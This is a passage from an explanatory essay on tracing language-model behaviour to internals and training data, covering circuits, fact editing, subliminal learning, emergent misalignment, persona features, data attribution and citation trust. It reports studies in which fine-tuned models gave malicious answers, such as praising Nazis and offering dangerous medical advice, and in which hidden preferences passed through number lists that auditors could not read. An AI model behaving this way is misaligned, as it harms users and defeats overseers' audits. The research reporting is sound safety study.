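Later work has made some progress. *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Mechanism*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, repeated the approach on GPT-2 and found interesting structure, along with hints that different tools may divide the same mechanism differently. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) automates the grouping by having a language model sort the 50 most influential features. The model is told to prefer names that make the graph easy to read and not to group features by grammar. The resulting diagrams should be clear, but their labelled groups would leave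 out any grammatical pattern that an answer depended on.

Labelling features is hard even for people. Ameisen and colleagues at first thought the feature for 6 + 9 detected sums ending in 5. With addition, they could check each feature on all 10,000 pairs of numbers below 100. No such complete check exists for features such as one that seems to represent reluctance to answer.

### Many circuits for one behaviour

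A circuit is a part of the network that can account for a behaviour. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) investigated whether the usual tests identify a single circuit. They trained tiny networks on functions such as XOR, which gives 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. One can compute XOR as "at least one, but not both" or as "the first without the second, or the second without the first", and get the same answers through different intermediate steps.

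One network, with two hidden layers of three neurons each, was small enough for researchers to list every circuit. They found 85 that computed XOR perfectly on their own. The neurons in each of these circuits could be interpreted as logical steps in 536 ways on average, giving about 45,500 explanations in total. The researchers also started from two algorithms and looked for neurons that behaved like the algorithms' steps under intervention. Both algorithms fitted perfectly, in 159 ways altogether.

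The problem grew with network size. The median number of circuit-based explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers went from two neurons each to five. The problem shrank when a network had to learn several functions at once, at least up to four. Language models learn a vast number of things, so the problem might be smaller in them, but these toy networks are too different from language models to settle the matter.

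*All Circuits Lead to Rome* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2026) found a similar problem in real language models. It studied a task in which GPT-2 must continue a sentence such as "Anna and Tom went out, and Tom gave a book to" with the right name. The researchers searched for one circuit, then for another while penalising any connection the first had used. Both circuits ranked the right name above the wrong one every time. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections and shared only 96, or 4.1 per cent of all the distinct connections. Chen, Jin and colleagues conclude that a circuit is one of many valid ways to carry out a task.

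However, a circuit that can do a task alone may not be the one that does it in the full model. When the researchers removed the first circuit's connections and kept the rest of the network, accuracy fell to 46 per cent, about chance. More than nine tenths of the second circuit remained, but it didn't do the task in the first one's place. Either the connections the two circuits shared were essential or the rest of the network interfered.

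Makou and colleagues interpret differences between circuits more reassuringly. In their task, a model sees a sequence such as "A B C D", later sees "A B C" again, and should write "D". They extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models with up to 1.4 billion parameters, searching with common tokens in some cases and rare ones in others. The circuits looked different, and those for rare tokens were larger. But connections found with one kind of token also helped with the others, and in all but the smallest model, a core of connections shared by most token groups achieved at least 99 per cent of the circuits' performance. The differences came from the search, not from different ways of copying. The same tests did detect a difference in small models that used separate components for two rules.

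These results support claims about what a model computes more strongly than claims about exactly which parts compute it. The claim that the model works out the last digit separately could still be true if another search found different features. Likewise, the importance of matching names in van Dort and Heuss's study is probably a more reliable finding than the role of one head in layer 15.

In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) shows how a group of neurons can seem more important for recalling capital cities than it is. Yavuz set 12 chosen neurons in Qwen3-0.6B to zero while the model answered questions about capitals. The correct answer's lead over the wrong one fell by 27 per cent, while zeroing 12 random neurons did almost nothing. But when Yavuz instead gave the chosen neurons the values they had on questions about other capitals, the answers barely changed.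 The neurons had nearly the same values on every question, so they showed no sign of carrying information about any particular city.

In a second experiment, Yavuz used two-step questions, such as one that leads from *The Lion King* to Simba and then to Scar. Copying the activations of 12 neurons from the first step alone made three small models begin with the intermediate answer, such as Simba, in 26 of 32 cases. The full group was rarely necessary. In 17 of the 28 cases where it reversed the model's preference, either of two non-overlapping sets of neurons could do the same.

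The choice of replacement values matters. Van Dort and Heuss copied theirs from a matched run, which is a better test than setting them to zero. *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts* (2026) warns that patching results depend on the prompts, the replacement and the measure, and that they show a contribution under one set-up rather than a complete algorithm.

The level of detail also affects what a circuit explains. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) compared circuits in five models. Circuits made of whole components were consistent across examples of the same task, but different tasks used largely the same MLP layers. Circuits made of single neurons were specific to a task but varied from one example to the next.

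Researchers are working on more stable methods. Makou and colleagues recommend repeating a search and keeping the connections that most runs select. *Certified Circuits* (2026) seeks formal guarantees that a circuit will survive small changes in the examples used to find it.

Méloux and colleagues point out that having several explanations may be acceptable if the aim is to predict or control a model. It is less acceptable if the aim is to find out where an answer came from. Suppose an answer is also overdetermined inside the network, because one circuit can produce "Berlin" from the passage and another can produce it from stored knowledge. An account of either circuit would correctly describe how the model can produce the answer, but it would not establish which circuit did.

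### Finding a fact and editing it

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase and Bansal, 2023) reports that one can also change a fact in a language model by editing weights in a different place from where methods such as causal tracing locate it. This matters because researchers have often used causal tracing to find the layer that matters most for a fact, edited the weights there, and taken a change in the model's answer as confirmation that they had found the right place.

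The two findings are compatible. If an early layer retrieves "Paris" for the Eiffel Tower, an edit to a later layer can still override it, so a successful edit is weak evidence about where a fact is stored. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* adds that a successful edit doesn't show that the edited location was necessary, that it was the best one, or that edits work better where tracing gives a stronger signal.

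Later work suggests the relationship varies between models. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) studied two models that write by filling in masked words instead of always working from left to right. In one of them, LLaDA, the layers that tracing picked out were also the best to edit, with a correlation of 0.98. In the other, Dream, the correlation was only 0.33, because edits worked across a much wider range of layers. Three ways of locating the fact agreed closely in both models, so Dream's low figure doesn't mean the tracing failed.

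Tracing can be unstable too, at least when it is used to identify a single layer. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) describes tracing "Paris" to layer 16 with the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in the middle of", but to layer 12 with "You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of". These are only a few examples, but testing only one wording would have given a misleadingly precise location.

Van Dort and Heuss turned model components up and down and showed that those components can control citations. Their experiment doesn't show that only those components determine whether the model cites.

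### Why training produced the mechanism

Part of the addition mechanism follows from the network's design. Ameisen and colleagues show that a feature can't detect a particular sum directly from the two numbers. Before the network applies its cut-off, a feature that responds to $a$ and $b$ has the form $f(a,b) = u(a) + v(b) + c$, and it is active only when this is positive. It follows that

$$f(1,4) + f(2,3) = f(1,3) + f(2,4).$$

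A feature for "the sum is 5" would have to be active for both pairs on the left. At least one of the pairs on the right would then activate it too, although their sums are 4 and 6. The network therefore needs an intermediate step, which the addition-table features provide.

This explains why there must be an intermediate step, but not why training produced a table of last digits alongside an estimate, when it might have produced something closer to carrying. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes the general difficulty that people specify how models learn, but not what they learn.

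The origin of the citing mechanism is just as unclear. Llama may have learned to match names by training on web pages with footnotes, or later on examples of cited answers. Or it may have learned to detect repeated names for some other purpose, and later training may have adapted that ability for citing. Any of these histories could leave the same components in the finished weights, so patching the components can't distinguish between them. Telling them apart would require the training data, along with either copies of the model saved during training or new models trained without some of the text.

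## When the training data are known but the behaviour is not understood

Researchers seldom have a language model's complete training data, but they can keep a complete record of a short extra stage of training. They fine-tune a finished model on a few thousand examples they chose themselves and compare it with a model fine-tuned on something else. If the two models behave differently by more than chance would produce, the difference between the examples is the cause. Two well-known experiments of this kind show about as clearly as possible which data caused the behaviour, but they don't explain why the model behaves as it does.

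### Preferences carried by numbers

In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported that a language model can pick up another model's preferences from lists of numbers, an effect they named subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, ran the experiment like this:

1. They instructed a "teacher" model to love a particular animal.
2. They asked the teacher to continue sequences of random three-digit numbers.
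3. They discarded every reply that contained anything except numbers in the requested format.
4. They fine-tuned a "student", a fresh copy of the original model, on 10,000 of the remaining replies. The student never received the instruction about the animal.
5. They asked the student questions such as what its favourite animal was.

Before this training, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct mentioned wolves in 8.9 per cent of its answers. After training on numbers from a teacher model that favoured wolves, it mentioned them in up to 50.4 per cent with its default system prompt, a standing instruction that comes before the user's question. The figure reached 97.9 per cent when the system prompt used in both training and testing called it ChatGPT.

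The size of the effect depends heavily on how the student is trained. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) reports results for students trained on 25,800 sequences from a teacher model with a preference for cats. The student named the cat as its favourite animal 3 per cent of the time when training adjusted all of its weights, and 87 per cent of the time when training used a rank-1 LoRA adapter. LoRA keeps each original weight matrix $W_0$ fixed and learns an addition to it, the product $BA$ of two thin matrices. The rank is the number of independent directions in which this product can change the weights, so a rank-1 adapter restricts training the most.

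Nief and colleagues found that transfer was weak at very low and very high ranks and disappeared without an adapter, and concluded that it was an artefact of LoRA. But when Feng and colleagues chose the best learning rate for each rank, transfer fell as the rank rose. They also got strong transfer from high-rank adapters by penalising large changes to the weights, or by adding more sequences. Transfer therefore seems to depend mainly on how tightly training restricts the student, and LoRA is one way to restrict it.

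Cloud and colleagues found transfer only when teacher and student started from the same base model. Their theoretical explanation is that if two models begin with identical weights, training one on the other's outputs will, under suitable conditions, move its weights in a direction aligned with the change in the other's weights. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) tested how much the two models must have in common, using small models that differ in controlled ways. They counted transfer as successful when a student gave the teacher's preferred animal a higher probability than any control student did. The control students had trained on numbers from a model with no added preference.

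| Teacher and student | Share of runs that succeeded | Median rise in the animal's probability in those runs, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same initial weights, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different initial weights, same order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Different initial weights and order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different model families (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 |

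All of these success rates are well above chance, so a shared base model isn't strictly necessary, but without one the effect is usually tiny.

### Why reading the numbers doesn't help

Suppose an auditor has all of a student model's fine-tuning data and wants to know why the model prefers owls. The auditor will find thousands of lines like "654, 823, 571, 298, 436". None of them is a supporting source for anything about owls, but together they are a contributing source, since student models trained on other numbers don't acquire the preference. Hadley and Gultepe (2026) point out in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* that tracing the behaviour to the right data would not show how the two are related.

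GPT-5.4-mini failed to spot the pattern in such datasets when Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026) tested it in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*. They had it look at examples and propose, over many rounds, the instruction that the teacher might have received. It named the right animal in none of 20 attempts. For the numbers from a cat-loving teacher, one proposed instruction was to be a strict solver of number puzzles.

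Their own method named the animal in 18 of 20 attempts, because it uses the original model to interpret the numbers. Let $s^*$ be the teacher's real instruction and $s$ a guess. The average loss of the original model on the teacher's replies, when it receives the guess as its instruction, is

$$\mathcal{L}(s) = \text{constant} + \mathbb{E}_x\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(p(\cdot \mid x, s^*)\,\|\,p(\cdot \mid x, s)\big).$$

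The last term measures how far the model's probabilities under the guess differ from those under the real instruction, averaged over the questions $x$. It is zero when the guess is right, so in theory one could identify the instruction from the numbers. Hu and colleagues search for an instruction that makes the loss small. They first optimise a string of vectors in place of the instruction, then ask the model to put those vectors into words, and keep the sentences that best predict the data.

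The numbers therefore contain information about the animal, in the form of small shifts in how often the model writes certain numbers. Someone who doesn't know how often the model usually writes them can't recognise these shifts. Recovering the instruction still doesn't explain the student's behaviour, because Hu and colleagues also recovered the right animal from datasets that had no effect on the student.

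Researchers disagree about how the numbers come to carry the preference and how the student model picks it up. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's sequences with random numbers, matching only how often the teacher began a reply with each number. In Pythia models, 40 to 92 per cent of the transfer survived, so these simple frequencies carried much of the signal. In OLMo models, only 5 to 36 per cent survived, and earlier studies of chat models had found that similar changes removed nearly all of the transfer.

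Hadley and Gultepe asked whether the link between animals and numbers is meaningful, as it would be if a model that favours cats wrote more nines because cats have nine lives. They added random noise to the weights of the original model and used the noisy version as both teacher and student. Noise should weaken meaningful associations, but transfer became 1.9 times stronger in Gemma and 1.3 times stronger in Llama. This suggests that accidental connections in the weights carry much of the signal, which would also explain why a different model can't easily learn it.

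The student's preference can also depend on wording unrelated to animals. The 50.4 per cent figure for wolves came from a student trained and tested with the same system prompt, which named it as Qwen. With an empty system prompt in testing, the figure was 12.9 per cent. When Nief and colleagues switched the adapter on only at the word "Qwen" in the prompt, this restored most of the effect for cats and eagles. An auditor reading the numbers in the training data would have no reason to suspect that the effect depended on the model's own name.

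### Insecure code and broad misbehaviour

The other experiment uses training data that anyone can read. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks in which the assistant wrote code with security flaws, without being asked to and without warning the user. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, including praise for Nazis and dangerous medical advice. The researchers called this emergent misalignment.

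The rate of misaligned answers depends on the questions. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that Betley and colleagues found misaligned answers in 20 per cent of samples on eight questions they had selected, but in 6 per cent on 48 questions they had fixed in advance.

Betley and colleagues also trained models on two control datasets, which Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) describe in *Conditional misalignment*. One paired the same requests with secure code. The other kept the insecure code but changed the requests so that the user asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security class. Neither control produced broad misalignment.

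The insecure code alone can't account for the behaviour, because the models in the teaching control trained on the same code as the models that became misaligned. The control models had also learned their task, since *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) reports that they wrote insecure code about as often as the misaligned models. Betley and colleagues suggested that the request matters because it allows an innocent explanation of the assistant's behaviour.

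But the effect had not vanished completely. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on the teaching data and found almost no misalignment on the usual questions. When they presented the same questions as material for a class, 7.1 per cent of the answers were misaligned. The figure for GPT-4o was only 0.3 per cent. In some models, the teaching requests may therefore have tied the misbehaviour to the teaching context instead of preventing it.

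Emergent misalignment is also less general than the first reports might suggest. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, reproduced it in GPT-4o but found it consistently in only 2 of 12 open models, both with more than 200 billion parameters. It usually appeared late in training. On average, the models had learned 93 per cent of the coding task by the last checkpoint before misalignment appeared. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that the effect is sensitive to minor properties of the training data, and that it seemed easy to reverse largely because of differences in response length.

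### Persona features as a missing step

A coding example and a question about earning money have little obvious in common, so explaining the behaviour requires finding something inside the model that connects them. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI looked for this connection in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), using a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a model's activations into features much like those in an attribution graph. They compared GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning on insecure code or on bad advice about subjects such as health and car maintenance. From 2.1 million features, they selected the 1,000 whose activity had risen most, then tested which of these affected behaviour.

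The researchers called the most important feature the "toxic persona". In ordinary text, it activates most strongly on quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening it in the original GPT-4o produced misaligned answers, and suppressing it in the fine-tuned models reduced misalignment. Several other influential features were related to sarcasm.

Wang and colleagues propose that a model learns to imitate many kinds of character during pretraining. Unpleasant characters would plausibly give bad code or advice, so fine-tuning on such answers lowers the training loss by strengthening those characters. They also behave badly in other situations, so the model does too. The proposal also fits the teaching control, since a helpful teacher would supply insecure code when a class needed it.

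This account explains the behaviour better than the list of training examples does, because it identifies a part of the model that affects the behaviour and predicts what will happen when researchers strengthen or suppress that part. Tracking the feature also gave an early warning of misalignment, because its activity had already risen noticeably when 5 per cent of the training examples were bad and the model's answers still showed none.

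Nadaf tested whether the persona exists before fine-tuning, using Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. He gave the untouched model identical responses under two descriptions of the speaker, one reckless and one cautious, and recorded how its activations differed. The differences gave a small set of directions that were similar for four unrelated subjects, including code. Removing those directions from the activations throughout fine-tuning reduced misaligned answers from 27.7 per cent to zero, while removing random directions made no difference. Adding them to the untouched model produced misaligned answers up to 45.4 per cent of the time.

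The experiment is good evidence that the directions existed beforehand and can produce the behaviour. The fall to zero is harder to interpret, because the intervention also stopped the model from learning the narrow task. Nadaf's model also did not reproduce the original contrast. After 375 steps, the models trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8 to 5.2 per cent of the time, and those trained on the teaching data did so 4.5 to 8.0 per cent of the time. Results from this model therefore can't explain why the teaching requests helped in GPT-4o.

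### Where the personas come from

Under the persona account, provenance has to be traced back to the pretraining data, which the researchers don't control. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) tried to find the kind of text behind persona features in four open models. They didn't have the models' pretraining data, so they ranked a million web documents from another collection by how strongly each activated a feature. The top documents included stories about villains, accounts of domination and abuse, and sarcastic opinion pieces.

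They then fine-tuned three of the models on selected documents, lightly cleaned up and paired with suitable requests. This didn't reliably produce misalignment. The highest rate was 4.6 per cent, in a model that gave incoherent answers 32 per cent of the time. When the fine-tuning data were instead new questions and answers that GPT-4o-mini wrote, inspired by the same documents, the rate reached 10.4 per cent with far less incoherence. Questions and answers inspired by random documents gave 4.0 per cent in a comparable test, so the subject matter contributed, but so did the format or the machine-written style.

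Vetter and colleagues acknowledge that their ranking is correlational. A document can activate a feature strongly without having helped to create it. The fine-tuning results don't settle whether it did, because text that can't make an already trained assistant malicious might still have taught the model what villains are like during pretraining. Testing that would require leaving such text out of pretraining.

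### Scoring documents by their effect on a concept

Several groups have now joined training data attribution to work on internals, so that one calculation runs from a document to a part of the model. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, start from the standard influence formula, which estimates how removing a document would change the loss on one particular answer. That is a poor target for a trait such as malice, which can appear in any number of different answers. They therefore choose a direction $v$ in the model's activations that represents the trait. The activation of the concept on a query $q$ is

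$$f_v(q, \theta) = v^{\top} a(q, \theta),$$

where $a$ is the vector of activations at one layer. The gradient of this quantity takes the place of the gradient of the query's loss:

$$\text{change in } f_v(q) \approx \frac{1}{n}\, \nabla f_v(q, \hat\theta)^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla L(z, \hat\theta)$$

The right-hand side still contains the document's own loss because the model learned from the document by predicting its words. A negative result means that removing document $z$ would weaken the concept, so the document strengthened it.

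In one example, a fine-tuned model answered a question about revenge by recommending a weapon, and also mentioned identity checks and privacy. The standard formula favoured training examples about legal terms, tax relief and restaurants, much like the surface matches common in other influence rankings. Concept Influence favoured examples about oppression, conspiracy theories and crime.

Kowal and colleagues tested the scores by retraining. They used four datasets in which half the examples were sound and half contained extreme opinions, bad medical advice, insecure code or mistakes in mathematics. Removing the highest-scoring examples before fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B lowered the model's score for "evil", as judged by another language model, and keeping only those examples raised it. Concept Influence did better than standard influence functions on all four datasets. Training examples can interact,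 so their separately measured effects may not sum to their combined effect.

Simpler methods sometimes work as well. If one ignores the curvature and the way each text's activations depend on the weights, the formula reduces to

$$v^{\top} \nabla_a L(z),$$

which needs no gradients with respect to the weights. An even simpler version, called Vector Filter, just measures how strongly the training example activates the concept. It scored 1,000 examples in 57 seconds, compared with 1,170 for Concept Influence, and that excludes the time needed to prepare the inverse Hessian.

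On a real collection of conversations, Vector Filter gave the best results. Fine-tuning on the whole collection raised a model's score for following instructions from 38 to 67, but also raised its "evil" score from about 0.5 to 2.3. Training on only the 5 per cent of examples that Vector Filter rated safest gave the same instruction-following score, with an "evil" score of 0.8. Vector Filter was much less reliable on the mathematical mistakes, whose content has no apparent link to the trait. The slower gradient calculation did better on these, and this is the kind of case where an account of causes is most needed.

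### Documents that help a component form

Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, use a component of the network as the target. They studied induction heads, attention heads that continue a repeated pattern. If a text contains "A B" and later "A" again, an induction head raises the probability of "B". For a head with weights $\theta_h$ and a score $P$ for how well it does this, the formula becomes

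$$\text{change in } P \approx \frac{1}{n}\, \nabla_{\theta_h} P^{\top} H_h^{-1}\, \nabla_{\theta_h} L(z),$$

where $H_h$ covers only the weights of that head.

For four Pythia models with 14 to 160 million parameters, they scored all the training text from the period when the heads develop. The highest-scoring text was often highly repetitive, such as XML files, LaTeX, computer code and meaningless strings like "AczgAczgAczg". This makes sense, because a model that can copy a repeated pattern will predict such text much better. But someone looking for the origin of a general ability to learn from context would probably not have started with such text.

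They then repeated that part of the training with changes to the data. Leaving out the high-scoring text, at most 10 per cent of the total, delayed or weakened the heads. Training on it twice made them develop sooner. Leaving out or repeating random text had little effect. These results measure the text's effect directly and confirm that the scores identify text that affects how the heads develop.

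Chen and colleagues describe the high-scoring text as necessary for the heads to develop, but their results support a weaker claim. The heads eventually reached similar scores with or without it. They also strengthened noticeably when the researchers randomly excluded 95 per cent of the text. Particular documents therefore affect when an induction head develops, but a great deal of other text can also produce it, just as many different documents can teach a model a widely repeated fact.

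The models' ability to learn from context rose and fell with the heads. Chen and colleagues take this as causal evidence that the heads support the ability. The result is consistent with their claim, but repetitive text might also improve the ability through other components. Switching off the heads in the retrained models would test the claim more directly. For models with 1 and 7 billion parameters, retraining would have taken too much computation, so Chen and colleagues only examined which texts scored highest.

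### A simplified model of refusal

Induction heads are unusually well understood. For most behaviour, nobody knows which component to choose. Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr (2026), in *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution*, avoid the problem by fitting a simple formula to the behaviour and using that as the target. They studied when Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct refuses a request. They selected 75 features from a sparse autoencoder and used linear regression to predict the log-probability of the phrase "I can't" from them:

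$$W = (X^{\top}X + \lambda I)^{-1} X^{\top} Y$$

$X$ contains the features' activity on thousands of prompts, $Y$ contains the log-probabilities, and $\lambda$ keeps the weights $W$ from becoming too large. Each weight shows whether a feature is associated with refusing or complying.

To score a training example, Habibi and colleagues train the model on it for one step and estimate how $W$ would change. The example may alter how the model represents the prompts, which changes $X$, or how likely the model is to refuse them, which changes $Y$. They report these two effects separately. They scored 200 examples this way, half of them refusals of harmful requests and half helpful answers to harmless ones. Many examples mainly affected features other than the intended ones. Retraining without such examples improved accuracy by up to 4.5 percentage points over training on all the examples.

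The weakness is the simplified model itself. The table compares its accuracy at predicting refusals with that of always guessing the more common outcome.

| Prompts | Always guessing the more common outcome | Simplified model |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful and harmless | 68.0% | 69.6% |
| Harmful only | 62.6% | 67.3% |
| Harmful only, with equal numbers refused and answered | 50.0% | 63.9% |

The formula barely beats guessing on the mixed prompts, so it leaves out most of what determines a refusal. Some of its weights are also misleading. One feature responds both to requests for conspiracy theories and to requests to find the subject line of a company email. The formula gives this feature a single weight, so the email requests make the feature count towards complying even when the request is for Holocaust denial. Habibi and colleagues accept that the formula shows only rough tendencies. An attribution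 based on the formula can therefore be wrong about the model even if it describes the formula accurately.

### Where the combined methods can go wrong

At their best, these methods can connect a document to a change inside the model, and that change to a change in behaviour. Researchers can test the first connection by retraining without the document and checking whether the corresponding feature weakens. They can test the second by suppressing the feature and checking whether the behaviour stops. Neither a ranking of documents nor a circuit diagram shows both connections.

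The scores still have the weaknesses of the gradients used to compute them. Concept Influence and Mechanistic Data Attribution approximate the curvature of the loss with EK-FAC and assume that a document's effect is a small change near the current weights. Habibi and colleagues' method takes one training step from a finished model, so it has the same limit as the tail-patch test. Retraining can correct for these errors, but researchers have so far done it only for fine-tuning and for small models.

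The ranking of documents depends on which internal target the researcher picks, and, as with circuits, several directions or components may fit the behaviour equally well. A document can also strengthen a feature without producing the behaviour. When Vetter and colleagues fine-tuned models on the unedited, human-written web documents that most activated each of 23 persona features, 21 of the features became more active, but the models didn't reliably become misaligned. A method that measured only feature activity would have counted most of those documents as causes of misalignment.

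Training data can also be known when the behaviour they produce is not understood, as subliminal learning shows. Hadley and Gultepe compared students trained on number sequences from two kinds of cat-loving teacher. One teacher had a "cat" direction added to its activations, and the other was instructed to love cats. Both students came to prefer cats. Training had added something very similar to the "cat" direction to the first student, at the same layer. Hadley and Gultepe found no such match at any layer of the second student, although its preference was at least as strong. Scoring the number sequences by their effect on that direction might therefore work for the first student, but would probably miss much of what the second one learned.

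## What checking, credit, debugging and legal explanation each require

A reader may want to know where a model's answer came from to check a date, an author to get paid, an engineer to fix an error, and a customer to learn why a company turned them down. They need different evidence, and what is enough for one can be useless to another. Most people who want to know where an answer came from don't need to trace it through training data to a direction in the model's activations.

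### Checking a claim

To check whether a statement is true, a reader needs a reliable text that supports it, whether or not the model used that text. A historian can legitimately write a date from memory and then look up a reference, and the footnote is as useful to readers as if the historian had copied the date. This is the strongest defence of ordinary citations, including those that software adds after the model has finished writing.

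A text that influenced the model can be less useful for checking its answer than one that didn't. The passage about a California professor may have helped a model guess where Alemayehu Shumye died, but nobody could use it to check that guess. A search run after the model answers can also find a page that is newer or more authoritative than anything in the training data.

The defence applies only to checking. A publisher who corrects a cited page can't assume that the model's answers will change, because the model may never have relied on the page. Searching for text that matches a finished answer also tends to find pages that support it, even if better pages contradict it, so someone checking a disputed claim should look for evidence against it as well.

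### Trust without checking

A supporting source protects readers only if they look at it. Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, studied how citations affect trust when people can check them but don't have to. In March 2024, they recruited 303 people online and asked each to type ten questions of their own. ChatGPT answered, the software cut long answers to three sentences, and participants rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10.

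The researchers randomly assigned participants to receive answers with no citations, one citation or five. The software produced the citations by sending ChatGPT's finished answer to Google and taking the top results, so none of the cited pages had shaped the answer. For 87 of the 197 people who received citations, it replaced these results with links from other participants' questions. Each citation appeared as a number, and hovering over it showed the web address.

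Ding and colleagues report that participants trusted answers with citations significantly more than answers without them, but trusted answers with five citations no more than answers with one. Random citations also increased trust, though less than relevant ones did.

Participants hovered over a citation in only 193 of the 1,976 answers that had one, or 9.8 per cent. They gave these answers lower ratings. Answers with random links that participants checked had an average rating of 7.55, compared with 7.73 for answers without citations, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

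Participants chose when to check, so the lower ratings don't show that checking reduces trust. Ding and colleagues theorize that people check answers they already doubt. Seeing an irrelevant address might also have made some participants more doubtful. To separate the two explanations, an experiment would have to assign people to check. Hovering is also a very weak form of checking, because it shows a page's address but not its content.

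The results are probably less certain than the published statistics suggest. The comparison of zero, one and five citations treats about 3,040 ratings as independent, but each person gave ten, and someone who trusts everything will give ten high ratings. The study also didn't measure whether the answers were correct, so it can't show whether relevant citations led people to trust the correct ones. Ding and colleagues note that people who report more trust in a questionnaire don't always rely on a system more. Still, any extra trust that random links produced was unjustified.

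### Paying authors

Wührl and colleagues argue that no single method of attribution can suit everyone with an interest in training data. A novelist might accept that a company trains on a book if the company pays, while an academic might supply articles for free but want citations. They propose that creators, publishers, platforms, AI companies and users negotiate what attribution should achieve in each case, and then choose among three criteria:

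- **Similarity.** An author gets credit if the output resembles their work. What counts as resemblance depends on the field. Programmers may care about the algorithm and not the exact code, and novelists about style or the structure of a story.
- **Causal influence.** An author gets credit if the output would have been different without their work, even if the two look unrelated.
- **Use in development or deployment.** An author gets credit because the company used their work to build or run the model, whatever the model later writes.

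Suppose a model writes a short guide to pruning old apple trees, and the company sets aside 60 cents for authors. Ana's blog post gives the same advice in nearly the same words, but she published it after the model's training ended, and no search program supplied it to the model. Ben's manual on pear trees was in the training data, and without it the model would have been much less likely to write this guide. Chloe's novel was also in the training data, but removing it would not have affected the guide. For simplicity, assume that no other works have a claim.

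| Criterion | Ana | Ben | Chloe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity | 60 cents | 0 | 0 |
| Causal influence | 0 | 60 cents | 0 |
| Use in development | 0 | 30 cents | 30 cents |

Each row has some merit, since the guide may take readers away from Ana, Ben's work helped to produce it, and the company did use Chloe's book. But it would be a mistake to treat one criterion as evidence for another, for example by telling Ana that the model learned from her, or by telling Chloe that because her novel's influence on this answer was zero, the company had not used it.

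Payment by causal influence has an odd result when works overlap, though it may look like the fairest of the three. If another website had copied Ben's manual and both copies were in the training data, removing either one would change very little, so Ben's leave-one-out effect and his payment would fall almost to zero. Wührl and colleagues cite a proposal to compensate creators using Shapley values, which would avoid this but give half the money to the copier. The calculations would also take far too much computation for large models, and since attribution methods often give different results, a company could choose the one that leads to the lowest payments.

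Similarity is easier to measure, but a scheme based on it would reward people for publishing pages that resemble likely answers. Paying authors for the use of their work in training requires only an honest record of the training data. With millions of works, each author's share of an answer would be tiny, so a licence fee for a whole collection would make more sense. Wührl and colleagues note that such blanket licences might satisfy some financial interests without detailed tracing, but that an author who wants a reputation as an expert needs credit by name.

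Developers might also design models to make contributions easier to trace. Wührl and colleagues describe a proposal to train separate parts of a model on datasets from known owners. A component called a router selects which parts to use, and its selections indicate which datasets contributed to an output. This would identify a dataset's owner, though not necessarily the author of a particular document in it.

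Finding a cause doesn't settle who is responsible. When GEMA, a German association of composers, lyricists and music publishers, sued OpenAI over song lyrics, OpenAI argued that users were responsible for any infringement their prompts caused. Wührl and colleagues report that this argument failed. A prompt is one cause of what a model writes, but when a model reproduces a long, unpredictable text that the prompt didn't contain, training on that text or a near-copy is also a cause.

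### Fixing an error

An engineer who traces an error wants to remove or change its cause, so finding a source that supports the error isn't enough. Suppose a shop's assistant tells customers they have 14 days to return goods, when they have 30. A search of the shop's files finds an old page that says 14 days. If the retrieval system never gave that page to the model, deleting it won't correct the answer.

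The engineer should first check which passages the model received, then ask the question several times with the old page removed and several times with "14" on that page changed to another number, such as "21". If the answer changes to 21 days, the page can control the answer, and correcting it should help. If removing the page has no effect, other passages may repeat the old rule, so the engineer should try removing all of them together. If the answer is still 14 days, the number probably comes from the assistant's standing instructions or its weights, and editing the files won't fix the problem.

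Changing training data requires stronger evidence, because it means retraining the model and may make it worse in other ways. The developer can list suspect documents using text matching or influence scores, preferably both, and should then repeat a short stage of training, or train a small model, without those documents and their near-copies. A comparison run should leave out the same amount of randomly chosen text. The developer should repeat both runs with different random seeds to see how much of the difference between them is due to chance.

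The tests should also cover abilities the developer wants to keep. For example, deleting the worked examples from Lee and colleagues' arithmetic data because of their low average influence would have been a serious mistake.

A developer can fix an error this way without knowing the mechanism, but knowing the mechanism may help them predict where the error could return. For example, a developer who tested Dubiński and colleagues' GPT-4.1 model only on the usual questions would have missed the misalignment that appeared when the same questions were presented as class material.

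### What European law requires

European Union law covers training data and individual decisions in separate duties. The duty on training data is in the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. *Article 53*, in the European Commission's consolidated text, requires providers of general-purpose models, such as the language models behind chatbots, to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of their training content.

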